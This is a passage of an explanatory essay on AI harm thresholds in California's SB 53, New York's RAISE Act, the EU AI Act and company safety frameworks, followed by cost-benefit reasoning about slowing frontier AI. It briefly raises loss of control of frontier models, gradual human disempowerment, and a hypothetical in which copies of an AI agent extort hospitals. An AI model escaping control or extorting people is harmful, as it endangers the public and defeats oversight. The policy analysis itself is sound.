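An earlier draft of the bill would have allowed some harms to be counted together. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes wording that covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The draft's threshold was more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final law sets a lower threshold for a single incident but no longer mentions linked incidents.

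Suppose copies of one AI agent use the same software flaw to extort $10 million from each of 200 hospitals over three months, for a total of $2 billion. Under the draft, the attacks would very likely have counted as one scheme. Under the final law, they would count together only if a court treated them as a single incident, a term the law doesn't define. A better rule would have been to count incidents together when they share a cause. Investigators would have one flaw to trace, and the law would not require adding up every accident involving a popular product.

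The reporting rules are broader, because a developer must report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes even one death or injury. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If 1,000 separate losses of control each killed one person, developers would have to report every one, so the pattern could become visible even though no single incident was catastrophic. The reports will still leave out most fraud and all job losses.

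### New York, Europe and the companies

New York's RAISE Act, the EU AI Act and AI companies' safety policies define large-scale harm differently, and some don't specify how large it must be. The table compares them.

| Rule | Size of harm | Can harms from separate events be added? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No |
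| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | The same | No |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | No figure | Yes in principle, but with no method for adding them |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not ruled out, but most slow harms fall outside it |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | "Severe" harm, with no figure | Yes, for manipulation over many interactions |

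New York moved towards California's rule by amending its RAISE Act. The original version used the term "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarises as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. The amendment replaced that term with "catastrophic risk" and specified a single incident, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

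Three linked attacks that killed 40 people each might together have reached the original threshold of 100, but none would reach the new one alone. The state's new oversight office can adopt rules to implement the law, so it might still clarify when linked attacks count as one incident.

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses the much broader concept of "systemic risk". It covers significant effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely because of a model's capabilities. A small harm to each of many users could therefore count. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Regulators can also consider how many people and businesses use the model.

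The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for others, and the code includes the possibility that one risk can set off another. Of these rules, this comes closest to covering the interactions that Bales and Kasirzadeh describe. But companies themselves decide how much risk is acceptable, mostly by setting limits on what a model can do, so nobody has to estimate the combined harm.

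Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if, among other conditions, the harm is measurable and either sudden or irreversible. A gradual rise in unemployment would usually not qualify, because it is neither. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe might be irreversible, because people could not regain control, but it would probably not be measurable enough to qualify. Google DeepMind's framework covers at least one harm that builds up slowly, the misuse of models to change people's beliefs and behaviour over many interactions.

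A company can also have a broader policy than the one it submits to a regulator. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy. So a company can consider combined harms even if narrow legal definitions don't require it to.

### One measure that reduces many harms

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI companies to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks of AI. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time to make AI safer. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for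 researchers to learn much about the dangers.

Amodei outlined possible legislation on 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test models, and regulators could block the dangerous ones.
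- Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work.
- Regulators would stop models from passing certain capability thresholds until safety had improved enough.

Suppose a slowdown of this kind would cut the probability of each of the ten $20 billion harms from 50% to 45%, and the probability of the $10 trillion pandemic from 1% to 0.9%. It would prevent $1 billion of expected harm from each of the ten, or $10 billion in total, and another $10 billion from the pandemic. If the slowdown costs $15 billion, it isn't worth adopting for the moderate harms alone or for the pandemic alone, but it is worth adopting for both, because it prevents $20 billion of expected harm overall.

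The slowdown is worth more if the harms make one another worse. If the ten harms occur independently and each pair that occurs adds $2 billion of damage, as in an earlier example, the slowdown prevents about $4 billion more in damage.

The sum should include only the harms that the measure would reduce. Criminals can clone voices with existing models, so slowing the development of new ones may do little to reduce voice-cloning fraud. If the slowdown reduced only three of the ten harms, it would prevent $13 billion of harm and would no longer be worth $15 billion.

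A measure can also make some harms worse. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to shut out competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of the rules but makers of small custom models can't. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if that revenue were $50 billion, but half if it were $100 million.

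Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which answers part of the objection. But a start-up trying to reach the frontier would still face the costs, and some safety advocates also worry about small models, because users can remove the safeguards. If concentration of power is one of the ten harms, rules that raised its probability from 50% to 80% would add $6 billion of expected harm. The slowdown would then prevent only $13 billion of harm overall, again less than it costs.

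Other critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) criticises Anthropic's experiment, in which it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors' capabilities. Häggström compares this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 km/h instead of stopping.

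thezvi supports many of Amodei's principles but doubts that risk reports and audits will have much force, since a company could write a report that met the rules without being candid. If the critics are right and the slowdown would achieve only a tenth as much as in the example, it would prevent $2 billion of harm. That would be a reason to look for a stronger measure, though a stronger measure would probably cost more too.

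### A separate remedy for each harm

When each harm needs its own remedy, the combined total is much less useful. What matters is how much harm each remedy prevents for its cost. Suppose a government is considering these three:

| Remedy | Cost | Harm prevented | Harm prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank checks on unusual transfers | $1 billion | $5 billion | $5 |
| Backup systems for hospitals | $2 billion | $6 billion | $3 |
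| Retraining for displaced workers | $4 billion | $2 billion | $0.50 |

The government would do better to fund only the first two measures, which prevent $11 billion of harm for $3 billion, than the whole package, which prevents $13 billion of harm for $7 billion. Someone who argued for the whole package because AI harms add up to $100 billion would be using that total to justify retraining that costs $4 billion and prevents only $2 billion of harm. The retraining might still be worthwhile if the workers were so poor that each dollar they lost mattered more than twice as much as a dollar of public spending. A different kind of retraining might also work better.

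The size of a harm is also a poor guide to how much to spend on it. A $50 billion harm that nobody knows how to reduce may call for research rather than a large programme. A $2 billion harm with a cheap remedy deserves immediate action.

Governments will usually combine the two kinds of remedy, and then the savings overlap. The fraud in the example has an expected cost of $10 billion, so a slowdown that removes a tenth of it saves $1 billion. If bank checks already prevent half of the fraud, the same slowdown saves $0.5 billion.

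Lawsuits are a more general remedy for separate harms, because they make companies pay for damage they cause through carelessness. Amodei wants new regulation to leave this liability in place, and thezvi agrees but thinks liability alone isn't enough. One reason is that lawsuits can't make a company pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, or for human extinction, after which no one could sue. A firm worth $1 trillion would go bankrupt long before it paid for a $10 trillion pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one.

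### Counting the benefits

AI's benefits can offset some of its harms. If the ten harms have an expected cost of $100 billion over a decade and AI brings benefits worth $400 billion over the same period, the expected net gain is $300 billion. Some people can still be left worse off, because a patient whose cancer is cured and a worker who has lost a career are usually different people. A government could tax some of the gains to compensate the worker.

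Extinction would end everyone's lives and prevent every later benefit that AI would have brought. People who expect AI to do enormous good therefore have more reason to fear extinction, but also more reason to regret delay. Amodei feels the harm of delay personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

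A simple calculation shows how these two considerations compare. Let B be AI's net benefit per year, T the number of years it would last if humanity survived, d the length of a delay in years, and Δp the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of extinction. The delay costs d × B and saves Δp × T × B, so it is worthwhile if

Δp > d / T

Doubling AI's expected benefits doubles both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction, so it doesn't change whether a delay is worthwhile. If the benefits would last 1,000 years, a one-year delay must lower the probability of extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. If we count only the next 40 years, roughly the remaining lifetime of the average person alive today, the delay must lower that probability by more than 2.5 points.

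Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Even if that delayed all of AI's benefits by six weeks, which is very unlikely, the required reduction would be about 1 in 8,700 over 1,000 years or 1 in 350 over 40 years.

The formula counts only AI's benefits. Adding everything else people would lose in an extinction would make a delay easier to justify. But a delay might not reduce the risk. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If that happened, people would wait longer for some of the benefits and could face as much danger or more.

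The formula also leaves out moderate harms that a delay would prevent, such as some of the cyberattacks. Preventing these harms can be enough to justify a delay when the reduction in extinction risk is slightly too small to justify it alone.

### Does worry about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics worry that focusing on extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

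Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

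The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
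| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

After correction for the large number of hypotheses tested, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual cutoff of 0.05, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. It is the only result that supports the critics, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in that experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

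The experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people dismiss present harms. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. They also can't show how politicians divide their time or charities their money, because worrying about two problems at once is easier than acting on both.

Concern about present harms may also get more people involved. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings about extinction have not led to sustained public action, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that try to mobilise the public, so they have practical experience of persuading people but also an interest in the result. A campaign for a measure that reduces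 both kinds of harm could reasonably lead with the present ones, as long as it didn't exaggerate how much the measure would reduce them.
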